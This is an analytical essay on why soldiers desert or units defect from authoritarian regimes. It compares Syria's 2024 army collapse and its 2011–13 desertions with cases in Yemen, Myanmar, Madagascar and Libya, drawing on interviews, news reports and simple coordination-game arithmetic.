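Syria is a good test of the effects of group membership and complicity, though not of revolutionary origins, because the regime began with a coup. The Asad family are Alawites, a minority that RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, estimates at 10 to 13 percent of Syrians. Alawites dominated the army's senior ranks. Most Alawite officers stayed with Bashar al-Asad after the 2011 uprising, as McLauchlin's 2010 argument implied they would. Thirteen years of war against Syrian towns should have bound them to him more tightly, since they now had much more to answer for.

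On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that controlled Idlib in the north-west, attacked with allied factions. Aleppo fell on 29 November and Hama on 5 December. By the morning of 8 December the rebels were in Damascus and Asad had fled. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 attackers faced at least 60,000 troops.

Many units were far below their official strength. Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript, told Reuters (*How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, 2024) that his outpost near Idlib had three soldiers instead of nine, and that their superiors did not trust one of the three with a gun. Khouli earned about $40 a month, and men with money paid officers $100 to get out of serving. Some officers sent soldiers home and collected their salaries. An Iraqi militia commander knew of a platoon of 30 with only eight men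 present.

When a rebel convoy approached, Khouli's commander phoned from another post behind the front line and ordered him to stand and fight. Khouli put his phone on airplane mode, changed into civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and left. "I looked back and saw everyone walking behind me," he said. Reuters could not verify the details of his account, but other soldiers told similar stories.

The army had also lost the foreigners who ran much of its operational command. According to Reuters, many Iranian advisers left in the spring after Israeli air strikes, and most Hezbollah fighters had gone home to Lebanon by October to fight Israel. A senior Alawite officer from the joint command in Aleppo told New Lines that the Russian advisers there had already planned to withdraw. On the morning of the attack, Turkey warned the Russians that the attack would begin within half an hour, and the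 Russians took another half hour to tell the Syrians. According to New Lines, Russia's air force took no part in the counteroffensive. Reuters reports that Russia did strike the rebels advancing on Hama and Homs, but that there were no effective ground forces to take advantage of the strikes.

Syrian commanders gave the units around Aleppo no clear plan. At an air base east of the city, more than 6,000 troops waited for orders to form a new defensive line. By the time the orders came, communications had broken down and nobody could find the general in charge, so the soldiers scattered. Near Hama, some commanders received orders to withdraw while General Suhail al-Hassan received orders to hold, and Syrian battalions briefly fought one another. Hassan's men did fight the rebels fiercely around the town of Qamhana.

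The regime kept threatening its soldiers. Air Force Intelligence accused its men of "laxity" at checkpoints and promised severe punishment for those who would not fight. But the army's leaders had rejected a proposal to fill the gaps around Aleppo by offering an amnesty to deserters and draft evaders.

### Why the bond did not hold

One explanation is that the bond between Asad and the Alawites had weakened before the attack. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, thinks that Asad broke an implicit pact with the Alawites by letting inflation destroy their living standards, though they had lost tens of thousands of men defending him. A military intelligence officer told Reuters that resentment was growing even among high-ranking Alawites. New Lines reports that more than 30,000 young Alawite men in the coastal regions had evaded conscription by the time the regime fell.

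This evidence is valuable because most of it concerns the years before the offensive, but it is mainly about pay and gratitude. An Alawite who could not feed his family might still have expected the rebels to kill him. The draft evaders may have dreaded a rebel victory as much as anyone and hoped that others would fight to prevent it.

The rebels may also have come to seem less dangerous. On 8 December, an armed rebel woke an Alawite soldier whose Republican Guard brigade overlooked the presidential palace. The soldier cursed Asad and agreed to work with the rebels. The rebel then took him to Homs, gave him food and money, and told him to go home to his family in Tartus. Former soldiers later queued at "reconciliation" centres. If Alawite troops had expected such treatment, they would have had less reason to fight to the end.

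The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The soldier from Tartus learned how the rebels would treat him only after his officers had vanished, and the troops west of Aleppo ran before they could see how the rebels would govern the city. The senior Alawite officer who spoke to New Lines was evidently not reassured, since he was living abroad while he awaited "reconciliation" with the new authorities. In the game, equal leniency towards defectors and loyalists would not have raised the cutoff either. Such leniency could still have mattered to a general choosing for a whole division, because it would have given him less reason to organise a last stand.

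The explanation that best fits the soldiers' accounts is that few of them expected anyone else to fight. With posts half empty and the foreign commanders gone, losing a few more men could open a stretch of the front. The regime could then fall below even the 11 percent cutoff, although its Alawite officers feared the rebels as much as they had in 2011. Drones also made staying more dangerous and missing officers made leaving safer, and both raise the cutoff. Years of bad pay and broken promises help explain why so few men were left. In the Tartus soldier's brigade, those who took leave never came back, and by September its strength had dropped from about 1,000 men to less than half that.

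This explanation works less well for Damascus and the Alawite coast, where Asad still had loyal, trained units that did not fight. Sayigh writes that the high command gave up its early attempts to form new front lines and became completely passive, which the army's general decay does not fully explain. He suggests the senior officers may have turned against Asad when they sensed he could no longer get foreign support. If so, they too were judging whether resistance had any chance, but there is little evidence of what they thought.

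In *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, Belhadj Klaz (2024) barely relies on shared fate to explain why soldiers kept fighting. He argues that the intelligence services kept a "zombie" army going by forcing soldiers to fight and sharing out some of the money they extracted from the war economy. The services' grip on the army led to corruption and desertions. Soldiers who had obeyed for these reasons would naturally stop once nobody was forcing or paying them. But the intelligence services' own elite troops were guarding Damascus, and this account does not make clear why they also gave up.

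### The killings of March 2025

The killings of Alawites in March 2025, three months after Asad fled, showed that the fear of revenge had been reasonable. They are weaker evidence of what Alawite soldiers expected in December, because people can underestimate a real danger. The soldier who reached Tartus with food and money a rebel had given him may well have thought he was safe, though other armed men might not treat him as kindly later.

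The killings alone do not show that the Alawites shared Asad's fate, because those who had deserted or turned against him may have fared better than those who served him to the end. Defection would not have protected an Alawite if the killers chose their victims by sect alone, but a man who had left early might have been safer if they were looking for particular officers.

### Evidence that does not depend on loyalty

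Observers often infer shared fate from the loyalty it is supposed to explain. They assume that Alawite officers who stay fear revenge and that those who leave have become less afraid. Used this way, the theory fits whatever the officers do. White (2023) makes the related criticism that expectations about Syrian officers in 2011–12 relied on an overly simple view of ethnic divisions and neglected professional and economic incentives.

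Evidence collected before anyone defected would be better. In a survey like Grewal's in Algeria, researchers could ask officers how they think a new government would treat them if they left early and if they stayed to the end. The difference between the two answers would directly measure the gap in the game. Private preparations would also be informative, since an officer who quietly moves his family abroad reveals something about his expectations, whatever he says in public.

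Researchers could also compare members of the same group who have different records, such as an Alawite army cook and an Alawite interrogator. If both fear revenge against Alawites as a group, both should stay. If complicity matters more, the cook should leave sooner. A credible amnesty would provide another test, because it should persuade insiders who stay because they expect to share the ruler's fate to leave, but not those who stay because they believe in the regime.

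Records of how new governments treat the old regime's insiders can show whether those insiders' fears were accurate. *Choosing Sides* (2026) examines whether wartime service or demonstrated loyalty during a civil war protected veterans from repression once a new regime took power. A similar study in Syria would need to establish which of the Alawites who died in March 2025, and which of those who survived, had served in Asad's army and when they had left it.

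## Soldiers who leave one by one and units that change sides together

Soldiers who leave alone and units that change sides together have very different effects on a ruler's chances, though both are forms of defection and many totals of "defectors" combine them. Farhan al-Khouli, the Syrian conscript who walked away from his outpost near Idlib in 2024, only had to make up his own mind, while a general who takes a division over to the opposition has to bring thousands of people and their tanks with him.

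| | A soldier leaves alone | A commander takes his unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The soldier, often with his family | The commander, though his officers and men can refuse |
| What needs coordinating | A route and somewhere to hide | Subordinates, supplies and contact with the other side |
| How superiors find out | A missed roll call, if anyone reports it | An informer beforehand, or the announcement itself |
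| What equipment goes along | Nothing, or a rifle | Vehicles, heavy weapons, sometimes a base |
| How fast the balance of force changes | Slowly, and recruits can fill the gaps | Within hours, and the opposition may gain what the ruler loses |

A soldier who leaves alone can go quietly, but getting away is not necessarily easy. Many Syrian soldiers decided to go long before they managed to escape, according to Syria Revisited's *The Failed Defection of Salman Duwaier*. One who stayed away after home leave told researchers for the Carnegie Endowment (2015) that his mother and brothers had asked him to go back. A deserter's officers may help hide his absence. *Defecting to Myanmar's Spring Revolution* (2024) describes officers who leave missing men on the books, collect their salaries and apply for loans in their names. The report is by People's Goal, a group founded by defected officers.

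Units that change sides together can bring far more equipment than soldiers who leave in ones or twos or small groups. In June 2026, four soldiers left a village post in western Myanmar with their weapons and ammunition, according to Chinland Guardian's *Four SSPC military soldiers defect to CDF-CDM Siyin with weapons* (2026). Two months later in Sudan, 21 commanders and 270 fighters reportedly left the Rapid Support Forces for the army with 37 combat vehicles, about one for every eight people. *Sudan says 21 RSF commanders, 270 fighters defect to army* (Abdel Rahim and Demir, 2026) attributes these figures to the side they joined.

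A ruler can usually survive a steady trickle of deserters, because losses do less damage when soldiers go home instead of joining the rebels and when the losses are scattered across many units. If 5,000 of his 100,000 soldiers go home, he still outnumbers 20,000 rebels by almost five to one, but if they join the rebels, his advantage drops below four to one. In an army of ten-man posts that each need six men to hold, if every soldier independently has a 20 percent chance of leaving, only about 3 percent of posts fall below six men. If 20 percent of the army leaves as complete posts, 20 percent of posts are empty.

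A commander who changes sides can do far more damage than a private who slips away at night, but unlike the private, he needs to know whether his officers will follow him. Any officer he asks could report him. If each has a 5 percent chance of informing, asking three officers carries a 14 percent risk of exposure, and asking ten carries a 40 percent risk. If he asks nobody, his officers may refuse his order or arrest him. He can reduce the danger by presenting the move as an ordinary instruction, as Colonel Tarhouni may have done in Tunis, or by asking for something soldiers find easy to accept, such as guarding a crowd.

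### Comrades who stay together or leave together

In *Desertion*, a study of the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin argues that soldiers keep fighting when they trust that the men around them also want to fight. They judge this from behaviour that demands effort or sacrifice, such as volunteering or putting up with hard training. Friendship or a shared home town is not enough. In a review of the book, Worsnop (2021) explains that without such proof of commitment, social ties can help soldiers who want to desert coordinate with each other. Two cousins in a platoon might each stay because the other stays, or they might desert on the same night.

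McLauchlin tested this on battalions of the Spanish Republic, which turned to conscription in 1937. Volunteers serving among conscripts were more likely to desert than conscripts serving among volunteers, so the men a soldier served with seem to have mattered more than whether he had volunteered. Worsnop doubts that the evidence fully separates trust from self-selection, because the Republic let militiamen leave when it turned the militias into a regular army, and those who stayed may have been the most committed. The comparison of volunteers and conscripts partly answers him, but nobody assigned those men at random, and volunteers placed among conscripts may also have had worse officers or a harder stretch of front.

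The theory also suggests that watching soldiers closely can lead some of them to desert. Pearlman, in a comment on the book, notes that threats can deter men who have actually tried to desert but are likely to push others into deserting. A committed soldier whose officers suspect him because of his class or ethnicity can no longer protect himself by fighting well.

### Yemen, March 2011

General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, commander of Yemen's First Armoured Division, came from the same village as President Ali Abdullah Saleh and had supported him for three decades. On 18 March 2011, gunmen on rooftops killed about 50 protesters near Sana'a University. Three days later, Ali Mohsen declared his support for the protesters and sent troops to guard their camp. Several other senior commanders also declared their support that day.

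The rest of the army did not follow. The Republican Guard, under Saleh's son Ahmed, put tanks around the presidential palace, and the defence minister said the armed forces stood by the president. The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* contrasts this split into loyal and disloyal units with Syria, where conscripts and low-ranking officers left their posts. Ali Mohsen's troops and the Republican Guard fought in the capital in September. Under heavy pressure from his Gulf neighbours, Saleh agreed to hand over power on 23 November, eight months after the general's announcement.

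In the coordination game, others follow a general who defects if he brings enough of the army with him, and Ali Mohsen may have brought too little. But the president's son would probably have stayed with his father however many soldiers defected, so we cannot infer the tipping point from Yemen.

Ali Mohsen's loyalty to Saleh was in doubt before the massacre. A leaked American cable from early 2010 described him as a political opponent of Saleh, and many Yemenis thought he resented the president's plans for Ahmed. He also had close ties to tribal leaders and to Islah, the main Islamist party, which had joined the protests. Hundman and Parkinson argue that such overlapping social networks can lead even well-trained, loyal commanders to disobey. A commander with these ties can also know that he has allies his men could join.

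### Myanmar since the 2021 coup

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and the first police officers joined the protesters within days. Frontier Myanmar reported that soldiers followed, but as individuals, and that many conflict analysts think an army collapses only when it loses whole units. One support group had counted roughly 10,000 defections by October 2022, about 8,000 of them in 2021.

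Mistrust probably helps explain why so few soldiers left together. A former sergeant told People's Goal that soldiers did not trust each other at all and that commanders had to report daily on what their men were doing. In McLauchlin's terms, these soldiers had little reason to fight for one another, but they also had nobody they could safely plan an escape with. They could get some help from outside their units. Two captains who had gone into hiding set up online groups that helped soldiers get out. DIIS's *Soldier Defections in Myanmar*, which summarises research by Ah Lynn and Helene Maria Kyed, concludes that most departures relied on collective support of this kind.

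New Mandala's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar*, Kyed's shorter version of that research, dates the first large collective defection to 2023. The defectors were an army-affiliated militia in Kayah State, not a regular battalion. Entire battalions then surrendered after ethnic armed groups launched a major offensive, Operation 1027, that October. Surrender by a surrounded battalion is weaker evidence of disloyalty than defection, though, because the commander has often already lost.

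The early totals overstate the damage to the army because they include people who were not soldiers. New Mandala counts about 4,000 soldiers and 10,000 police who had joined the resistance by 2024. People's Goal gives a total of more than 15,000 by late 2023, including militiamen. In 2023 USIP's *Myanmar's Military Is Smaller Than Commonly Thought* estimated that the armed forces had about 150,000 people, 70,000 of them combat soldiers, and had lost at least 21,000, or roughly one in eight, to casualties, desertion and defection since the coup.

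The army then began conscripting. The defence ministry of the National Unity Government (NUG), the resistance's parallel government, claims that 3,874 people defected to the resistance between July 2024 and August 2026 and that another 20,000 deserted, according to the Burmese broadcaster DVB (2026). Most were new conscripts. The ministry also claims more than 20,000 army deaths, which would bring total losses to about 44,000. But DVB reported in September 2026 that the army had conscripted more than 135,000 men in a little over two years, about three times as many.

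All of these figures are uncertain. The NUG has reason to exaggerate, and it can hardly count men who go home and hide. People's Goal, which relies on reports from armed groups and the media, recorded far fewer departures. In 2025 it counted 945 soldiers who defected and 157 who surrendered, compared with 1,231 taken prisoner, according to BNI's *Over 2,500 POWs, Defectors, and Surrenders Recorded in 2025*. About 80 percent of the people it recorded were new recruits. For September 2026 it counted only 12 defectors, 35 surrenders and 169 prisoners, DVB reported.

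The army has recovered much of its position. The Straits Times' *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on* (2026) attributes this largely to China, which brokered truces between the army and two of the strongest ethnic armed groups. In January 2026, 80 captured soldiers broke out of a resistance prison and crossed into Thailand, which returned them to Myanmar. Mathieson (2026), in *No Letup in Myanmar's Brutal Civil War*, thinks this casts doubt on activists' claims that the army's morale was collapsing. The resistance also loses fighters. DVB's *Surrenders in Bago and Sagaing regions; NUG reports 20,000 military fatalities* (2026) cites pro-regime media reports that 203 of them surrendered at one ceremony in September, though an earlier claim of 506 drew accusations of propaganda.

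### Madagascar, October 2025

In Madagascar, one unit's defection was enough to change the army's leadership. Protests over power and water cuts began on 25 September 2025. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, a unit stationed on the edge of the capital, said they would refuse any order to shoot demonstrators and joined thousands of them in the city centre, according to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025). The next day the unit claimed command of the whole military, according to Connor's *Madagascar* (DW, 2025). It installed its own choice as army chief, and the armed forces minister accepted him.

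President Andry Rajoelina fled the country that weekend. On 14 October he tried to dissolve the National Assembly by decree, but it impeached him anyway. Minutes later a CAPSAT officer, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army was in control, according to WBHM's *Military seizes power in Madagascar following anti-government protests*. Randrianirina became interim president on 17 October.

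CAPSAT probably could not have beaten the rest of the army in a battle, since AFP describes it as a contingent of administrative and technical officers, although DW called it an elite unit. Its claim to command the military came true because other forces accepted it. Its past may have helped, as Channels TV (2025) reported that CAPSAT had played a major role in the 2009 coup that first brought Rajoelina to power. Every officer in the capital knew this and knew that his colleagues did, so when the unit mutinied again, each had good reason to expect the others to give way. It is also possible that two weeks of protest had already worn down the army's loyalty and that any unit could have started the revolt, but events moved too quickly to tell.

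Ali Mohsen had an armoured division, but Saleh did not agree to give up power for eight months. The clearest difference from Madagascar is that Saleh's son led a well-armed force willing to fight for his father, while nobody in Madagascar's capital put up comparable resistance for Rajoelina.

### United and fractured defections

An army that changes sides together may be more useful to protesters when a ruler falls, but it may also cause more trouble afterwards. Kara Kingma Neu (2018) studied how armies responded to major protest movements between 1946 and 2015. In a united defection, the leadership changes sides on behalf of the whole military and can then use its strength to pursue bigger budgets or unelected posts. After Mali's officers arrested President Moussa Traoré in 1991, a council of 17 officers ruled without civilians until the opposition forced them to include some. In a fractured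 defection, only part of the army abandons the ruler, and the army is usually too divided to control what follows. Kingma Neu's example is Bangladesh in 1990, where junior officers turned against President Hussain Muhammad Ershad while senior officers stood by him. The civilian government that followed established oversight of the army.

Yemen shows the limits of this finding, because a divided army may be less able to rule but can still fight. Yemen's army fractured and did not take over the government, but civilians inherited two armed camps, and the country was in a full civil war within four years. By contrast, Mali, the warning case, held elections within about a year.

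Madagascar does not fit neatly into either category. On 11 October it looked like a fractured defection by a single unit. Three days later a colonel was speaking for the whole military and planning to have a committee of army, gendarmerie and police officers do the work of the presidency. A forecast of the transition that applied the finding to the first day's events would have underestimated the military's role.

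### When desertion turns into collapse

Scattered departures become dangerous when they leave many posts too weak to hold. In the army of ten-man posts, raising the share of soldiers who leave from 20 to 40 percent raises the share of failed posts from about 3 percent to 37 percent. By then it hardly matters whether the soldiers left one by one or as units. Those in the remaining posts can see that nobody is covering their flank, which gives them another reason to leave.

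*Why rebels stop fighting*, a study of Colombia's insurgents, looks for the reasons fighters quit in the organisation as well as in their own motives. It argues that military and financial setbacks weaken the rewards, beliefs and punishments that hold an armed group together, and that the same should apply to state armies with a central hierarchy. On this view, missed wages and unpunished absences should be an earlier warning than complaints about the ruler, which soldiers may have been making for years.

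McLauchlin's work suggests another sign: soldiers leaving in larger groups. If squads start leaving with their sergeants and weapons, soldiers must have begun to trust one another enough to discuss it, and fear of informers no longer stops them. Outsiders can observe this without knowing soldiers' private thoughts, because the people who receive deserters can record who arrived together.

Soldiers leaving in larger groups would still have been a misleading sign in recent wars. Whole battalions were surrendering in Myanmar in early 2024, but the army found new conscripts and China helped calm two of its fronts. In Syria that year, soldiers mostly left one by one before the rebel attack, so an observer waiting for larger groups to leave would have missed the danger. In both countries, it would have been more useful to know how many men were actually at each post and whether the army could replace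 those who left. A ruler may not have those numbers himself, because officers in both armies profited from hiding absences.

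## Partial defection: Syria and Libya in 2011

In a partial defection, enough soldiers and officials leave a regime to arm an opposition, but too few to bring the regime down. Yemen came close to this in 2011 before Saleh agreed to step down. In Libya and Syria, protests that began in the same few weeks turned into civil wars.

Suppose an army has 100 equal brigades and that one side wins quickly if it has at least four times as many brigades as the other. If 20 or fewer brigades join the opposition, the ruler wins quickly, and if 80 or more join, he falls quickly. Any number in between leads to a long war. But if 40 brigades go home instead of joining the opposition, the ruler keeps 60 and faces no army.

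For most people, a long war is worse than the army either staying loyal or defecting as a whole. Bahrain's forces stayed loyal in 2011, and the official inquiry counted 35 deaths. The UN human rights office later estimated that more than 306,000 civilians died in the first ten years of Syria's war, a far higher toll even allowing for Syria's larger population. But partial defection is not the worst outcome for everyone. Asad stayed in office for 13 more years, which he could hardly have done if the whole army had left him in 2011, and many rebels preferred fighting to living under his police. Such wars last partly because each side would rather fight than lose.

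Officers can end up in a war that almost none of them wants. In the coordination game, a loss that falls equally on every officer, such as war, does not change an individual's choice unless he could change the outcome alone, as a general with a division might.

In the simple game, officers with the same payoffs and nearly the same information either all obey or all defect. Partial defection is therefore more likely when their situations differ, or when soldiers who want to leave cannot organise to leave together. Libya's army split because some units had much more reason to stay than others, while in Syria soldiers left individually.

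### Libya, February 2011

Protests began in Benghazi, Libya's second city, on 15 February 2011, and the security forces shot at the crowds. Within about ten days the rebels held most of the east, because the garrisons in Benghazi and Tobruk had joined them, gone home or withdrawn. Gaddafi had expected his interior minister, Abdul Fatah Younis, to put down the revolt in Benghazi. Younis had taken part in the 1969 coup that brought Gaddafi to power, but on 22 February he joined the rebels. Temehu's *The Free Libya Armed Forces* claims he brought 9,000 soldiers with him, which is hard to believe because *Coup-proofing and Desertion*, a Leiden University thesis, puts all defections in the first month at 8,000.

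Mustafa Abdul Jalil, the justice minister, resigned on 21 February over the violence against protesters and soon headed the rebels' National Transitional Council. He brought no troops, but he gave foreign governments someone to deal with. Libya's deputy ambassador to the United Nations turned against Gaddafi the same day, and ambassadors in several capitals followed. Also on 21 February, two air force colonels landed their fighter jets in Malta and said they had refused orders to bomb protesters. They were seeking asylum and had a reason to say this whether or not it was true, but their flight did deprive Gaddafi of two aircraft.

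The split followed region more closely than tribe. A man speaking for the Warfalla, one of Libya's largest tribes, said on television in the first week of the uprising that Gaddafi should leave, yet Gaddafi's supporters held the tribe's main town, Bani Walid, until October. Region does not explain everything, since Misrata, Zawiya and Zintan, all in the west, also revolted.

The units closest to the Gaddafi family stayed loyal. His son Khamis commanded the 32nd Brigade, the best-equipped force in the country, which helped to recapture Zawiya in March and fought in the siege of Misrata. Another son, Mutassim, also led loyal troops. On 21 February, Stratfor's *Worrisome Signs of a Fractured Libyan Army* (2011) traced the rifts in the army to Gaddafi's efforts to prevent a coup. He had promoted officers for loyalty and played them off against one another, and Stratfor warned that the rifts could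 widen quickly once the regime began to weaken. This fits the contrast between neglected garrisons in the east and a favoured brigade near Tripoli. But the eastern soldiers also lived among the protesters, far from the forces that could punish them, so it is hard to tell how much neglect contributed to their defection.

Soldiers kept leaving Gaddafi's army for months. According to *Coup-proofing and Desertion*, only 10,000 to 20,000 of more than 50,000 remained by June, a loss of between 60 and 80 percent, though some of these men may have died in the fighting. Gaddafi still held Tripoli until August, because the loyalty of a few strong brigades mattered more than the army's total size.

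### Would Gaddafi have survived without foreign air power?

By mid-March Gaddafi's forces had retaken most of the coastal towns they had lost and were approaching Benghazi. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Two days later French aircraft attacked loyalist armoured vehicles outside the city, and NATO took over the air campaign at the end of the month.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Libya* (2011) claims that without intervention Gaddafi would still have been in power that December. The magazine's publisher exists to support the US air force, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But DefenceTalk's *Precision and Purpose*, a summary of a RAND study, similarly says that the air campaign kept Gaddafi from crushing the rebels and then helped them win.

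Borghard and Pischedda (2012), in *Allies and Airpower in Libya*, attribute Gaddafi's defeat to precision strikes combined with local fighters, which made foreign ground troops unnecessary. In Misrata, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), foreign advisers worked alongside the defenders, and the strikes depended on several other local conditions. The February defections were therefore essential to Gaddafi's fall, because they gave foreign aircraft local forces to support.

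Gaddafi would probably have survived 2011 without the NATO-led intervention, since he only had to hold Tripoli and his enemies were retreating. It is much less certain that he could have controlled the whole country. Misrata's defenders held out through months of siege, and a few loyal brigades would have struggled to occupy Benghazi, a bigger city.

Croissant and colleagues code Libya as a case of repression followed by the ruler's exit within a year. Unlike most rulers in that group, Gaddafi did not fall to pressure from inside the regime, and the army's initial decision to shoot might well have saved him if other countries had not intervened.

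### Syria from 2011 to 2013

Syrian soldiers who refused orders early in the uprising often had nowhere to go. By April 2011, the regime was executing men who avoided orders to attack demonstrators, according to *For Money or Liberty* (Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler 2015). Defectors told Human Rights Watch, for its report *Syria*, that they were surprised to find that the protesters they faced were unarmed, and that in a number of instances their commanders still ordered them to fire. One said he had seen an officer kill two soldiers for refusing in Daraa, the southern city where the uprising began.

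In June 2011 Colonel Hussein Harmoush publicly broke with the army after troops moved on Jisr al-Shughour, a town in north-western Syria. He crossed into Turkey and led a group of disaffected officers, but later recanted on state television in Damascus, as PRI (2013) reported. On 29 July another colonel, Riad al-Asaad, announced the Free Syrian Army (FSA), a loose grouping without a working chain of command. In an article reposted by Middle East Transparent, some of its early members said they would attack only if civilians or their own lives were in danger. By November, deserters interviewed by PRI (2011) wanted weapons to fight the regime.

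More prominent people left in 2012. In July, 85 members of the military, including a general, crossed into Turkey and joined some 2,000 former soldiers in a camp there, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The significance of defections in Syria* (2012). Manaf Tlass, a Republican Guard general whose father had been defence minister, left the same month. Prime Minister Riyad Hijab fled to Jordan in August and said the regime controlled only 30 percent of the country. Many observers expected Asad to fall soon.

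These departures embarrassed Asad without weakening him much. A Syrian prime minister did not command the army, and Tlass reportedly had been out of favour for a year. Using Al Jazeera's tracker, Ohl and colleagues found at least 70 senior officers who announced they had defected between June 2011 and March 2013. About half were colonels, and many had worked in infrastructure and logistics, where they had few combat troops to bring with them.

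### Interviews with Syrian deserters

The best evidence on why soldiers left comes from interviews that Ohl and two colleagues conducted in 2014 and 2015 with about 90 former military personnel. Most had deserted between late 2011 and early 2013, and nearly all were Sunni Arabs. According to the researchers' article in Good Authority, about half were conscripts and half volunteers, and two-thirds had deployed against the uprising. The youngest was 26, whereas a man drafted at 18 in 2011 would have been 21 or 22 when interviewed, so the sample leaves out the youngest conscripts.

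The *Online Appendix*, which covers much of the same fieldwork, explains how the team found participants. In Jordan, they started with two human rights organisations, a contact in Syria and a volunteer network, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. In Lebanon, where deserters felt especially vulnerable, local assistants handed out anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaire went to 60 people in total, so the percentages in the published work are probably based on about 60 people rather than 90.

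Almost all the deserters emphasised moral objections to what the army was doing. Albrecht and Koehler (2018) conclude in *Going on the run* that these objections built up over time, but that fear for one's own safety was more effective in triggering the decision to leave. They also found that neither battles that created a chance to escape nor the presence of safe havens explained individual decisions. Soldiers could also fear for their relatives. Lieutenant Mazen Alzayn told PRI (2013) that after what he saw in Jisr al-Shughour, his home town, he was thinking about his family's security and no longer about the country's.

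About 15 percent said the regime had offered them a bonus to stay, while nobody reported being offered money to leave. Eighty-two percent of the volunteers had worried that they could not support their families if they left, compared with half of the conscripts. Senior officers had far more to lose, including cars, land and opportunities for corruption. One pilot claimed that his job had come with a 15-day holiday in France.

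Corruption also helped soldiers desert. One man paid his officer 50,000 Syrian pounds to post him to Hama instead of Daraa, because his cousin in the FSA could help him escape from there. Another bought five days' leave and never came back. About half of the respondents later fought for the opposition, some partly because they needed food or pay. The best-funded groups were often jihadist, so poverty after desertion helped strengthen the most radical rebels.

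Friends and relatives made it feasible for soldiers to leave. *From disaffection to desertion* (Koehler and colleagues, 2016) argues that soldiers may already have views about whether leaving is worth the risk, but that people close to them persuade them to act and help them interpret what they hear. In The Daily Beast's *Fearful of a U.S. Strike, Defectors Flee the Syrian Army*, a former lieutenant who was helping others escape said that most soldiers contacted friends or colleagues who had already left.

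This finding needs some caution because the researchers also found many of their interviewees through personal contacts. Those contacts were less likely to suggest a man who had left without telling anyone.

A bigger problem is that the study includes no soldiers who stayed. If 800 of 1,000 soldiers have moral objections to the war, and a fifth of both the objectors and the others desert, 80 percent of deserters will report moral objections, even though the objections made no difference to who left. The study also misses men who died trying to escape, went to prison or reached Europe, and it probably under-represents those who were still fighting inside Syria. One deserter told The National, in *Syrian army troops stay only out of fear, says deserter*, that 99 percent of soldiers wanted to flee. He had no way of knowing this, and the researchers could not have tested it by interviewing only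 deserters.

The claim that sectarianism did not drive desertion has the same weakness. The sample was almost entirely Sunni Arab, so it cannot show how sect affected the chance of leaving. Respondents described friendly relations with Alawites before the uprising, and their accounts deserve some weight. But nearly all the deserters were Sunni, which suggests that sect mattered somehow, even if few of them left out of hostility to Alawites.

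### Why no large formation left

The questionnaire responses may help explain why Syrians left individually. Asked about March 2011, 74 percent agreed that other members of their unit were close friends, but almost 80 percent did not trust their immediate superior. Such soldiers might have confided in a friend, but they were unlikely to follow their commander into a mutiny. Three years of war may have darkened their memories, however, and the survey may have missed soldiers who trusted their superiors, because they may have been less likely to leave.

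Even friends rarely deserted together. One man told 15 fellow soldiers, all Sunnis, that he planned to desert, and only one joined him. The others thought it was too dangerous or expected to finish their service soon. The regime paid for information about likely deserters, and as the war became more sectarian, Sunnis grew afraid to talk about politics in mixed units. Alawites also held most of the important commands.

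Gaub (2014) writes in *Syria's Military* that the high command guarded against defection by disbanding several weak brigades, confining units it considered vulnerable, and doing most of its fighting with the Republican Guard, the Special Forces and two armoured divisions. Units that might have changed sides therefore had fewer chances to do so. Gaub also argues that desertion made the army more cohesive, because the most committed soldiers remained.

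Bribery may have had a similar effect. A discontented soldier who could buy his way out had less reason to take the much greater risk of organising a revolt. No one has tested this, but it would explain how corruption could both increase desertion and protect the army from mutiny.

The army was still too unreliable to use normally, and Ohl and colleagues describe how the regime turned to shelling, bombing, militias and Hezbollah. A few trusted men with artillery can destroy a neighbourhood, while searching it house by house takes hundreds of soldiers who can be trusted not to desert. Partial defection can therefore make a war more destructive even before the opposition is strong. The rebels did not depend only on defectors for weapons. A fighter in the north-west said in 2012 that his side had bought about 40 percent of its arms and ammunition through deals with the regime. He said the regime's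 officers sold them "not because they love the revolution, but because they love money."

### How many Syrians deserted?

By July 2014, estimates ranged from 20,000 to 100,000. Gaub says this was 15 to 50 percent of the original army, which implies that the army began with roughly 133,000 to 200,000 men. Ohl and colleagues put its strength in early 2011 at 295,000, which would make the same estimates 7 to 34 percent.

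Ohl and colleagues cite Gaub for "up to 100,000", and their article for Good Authority drops the "up to". All three mentions of 100,000 come from the top of one range, so the repetition does not make the figure more reliable.

The lowest estimate, 20,000 deserters, also looks doubtful. Active strength fell by 175,000 between 2011 and 2014, to 120,000. If the estimate were right, death, injury and unfilled vacancies would have to account for the other 155,000. Unfilled vacancies could explain a good part of the fall, because many Syrians ignored their call-up and are not counted in the desertion estimates. The number of deserters was probably in the tens of thousands, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

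### Libya and Syria compared

| | Libya | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Early centre of the revolt | Benghazi and the east, far from the capital | Many separate towns |
| Army before the uprising | More than 50,000 | About 295,000 |
| Who left | Garrisons as well as individuals | Almost entirely individuals |
| Forces that held | Brigades under Gaddafi's sons | Republican Guard, Special Forces, two armoured divisions |
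| Foreign military help | NATO air strikes against the regime | Hezbollah and Iran for the regime, Gulf money for the rebels |

Foreign support explains the different outcomes better than it explains the different patterns of defection. Libya's eastern garrisons defected about a month before the first air strikes, when they may have hoped for help from abroad but could not count on it. Syrian units did not change sides in 2011, before Hezbollah joined the war in force. The intervention in Libya turned a losing rebellion into a winning one, while Syria's rebels had no air force supporting them.

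Geography probably helped whole units defect in Libya. After Benghazi fell to the rebels, a commander in the east could change sides without crossing enemy territory, and his men could stay near their families. In Syria, a unit that rebelled in 2011 would have had loyal forces all around it. By late 2012 the rebels held much of northern Syria, but still no large formation joined them. Rebel territory was therefore not enough to bring whole units over, at least after the high command had tightened its control of the units it distrusted.

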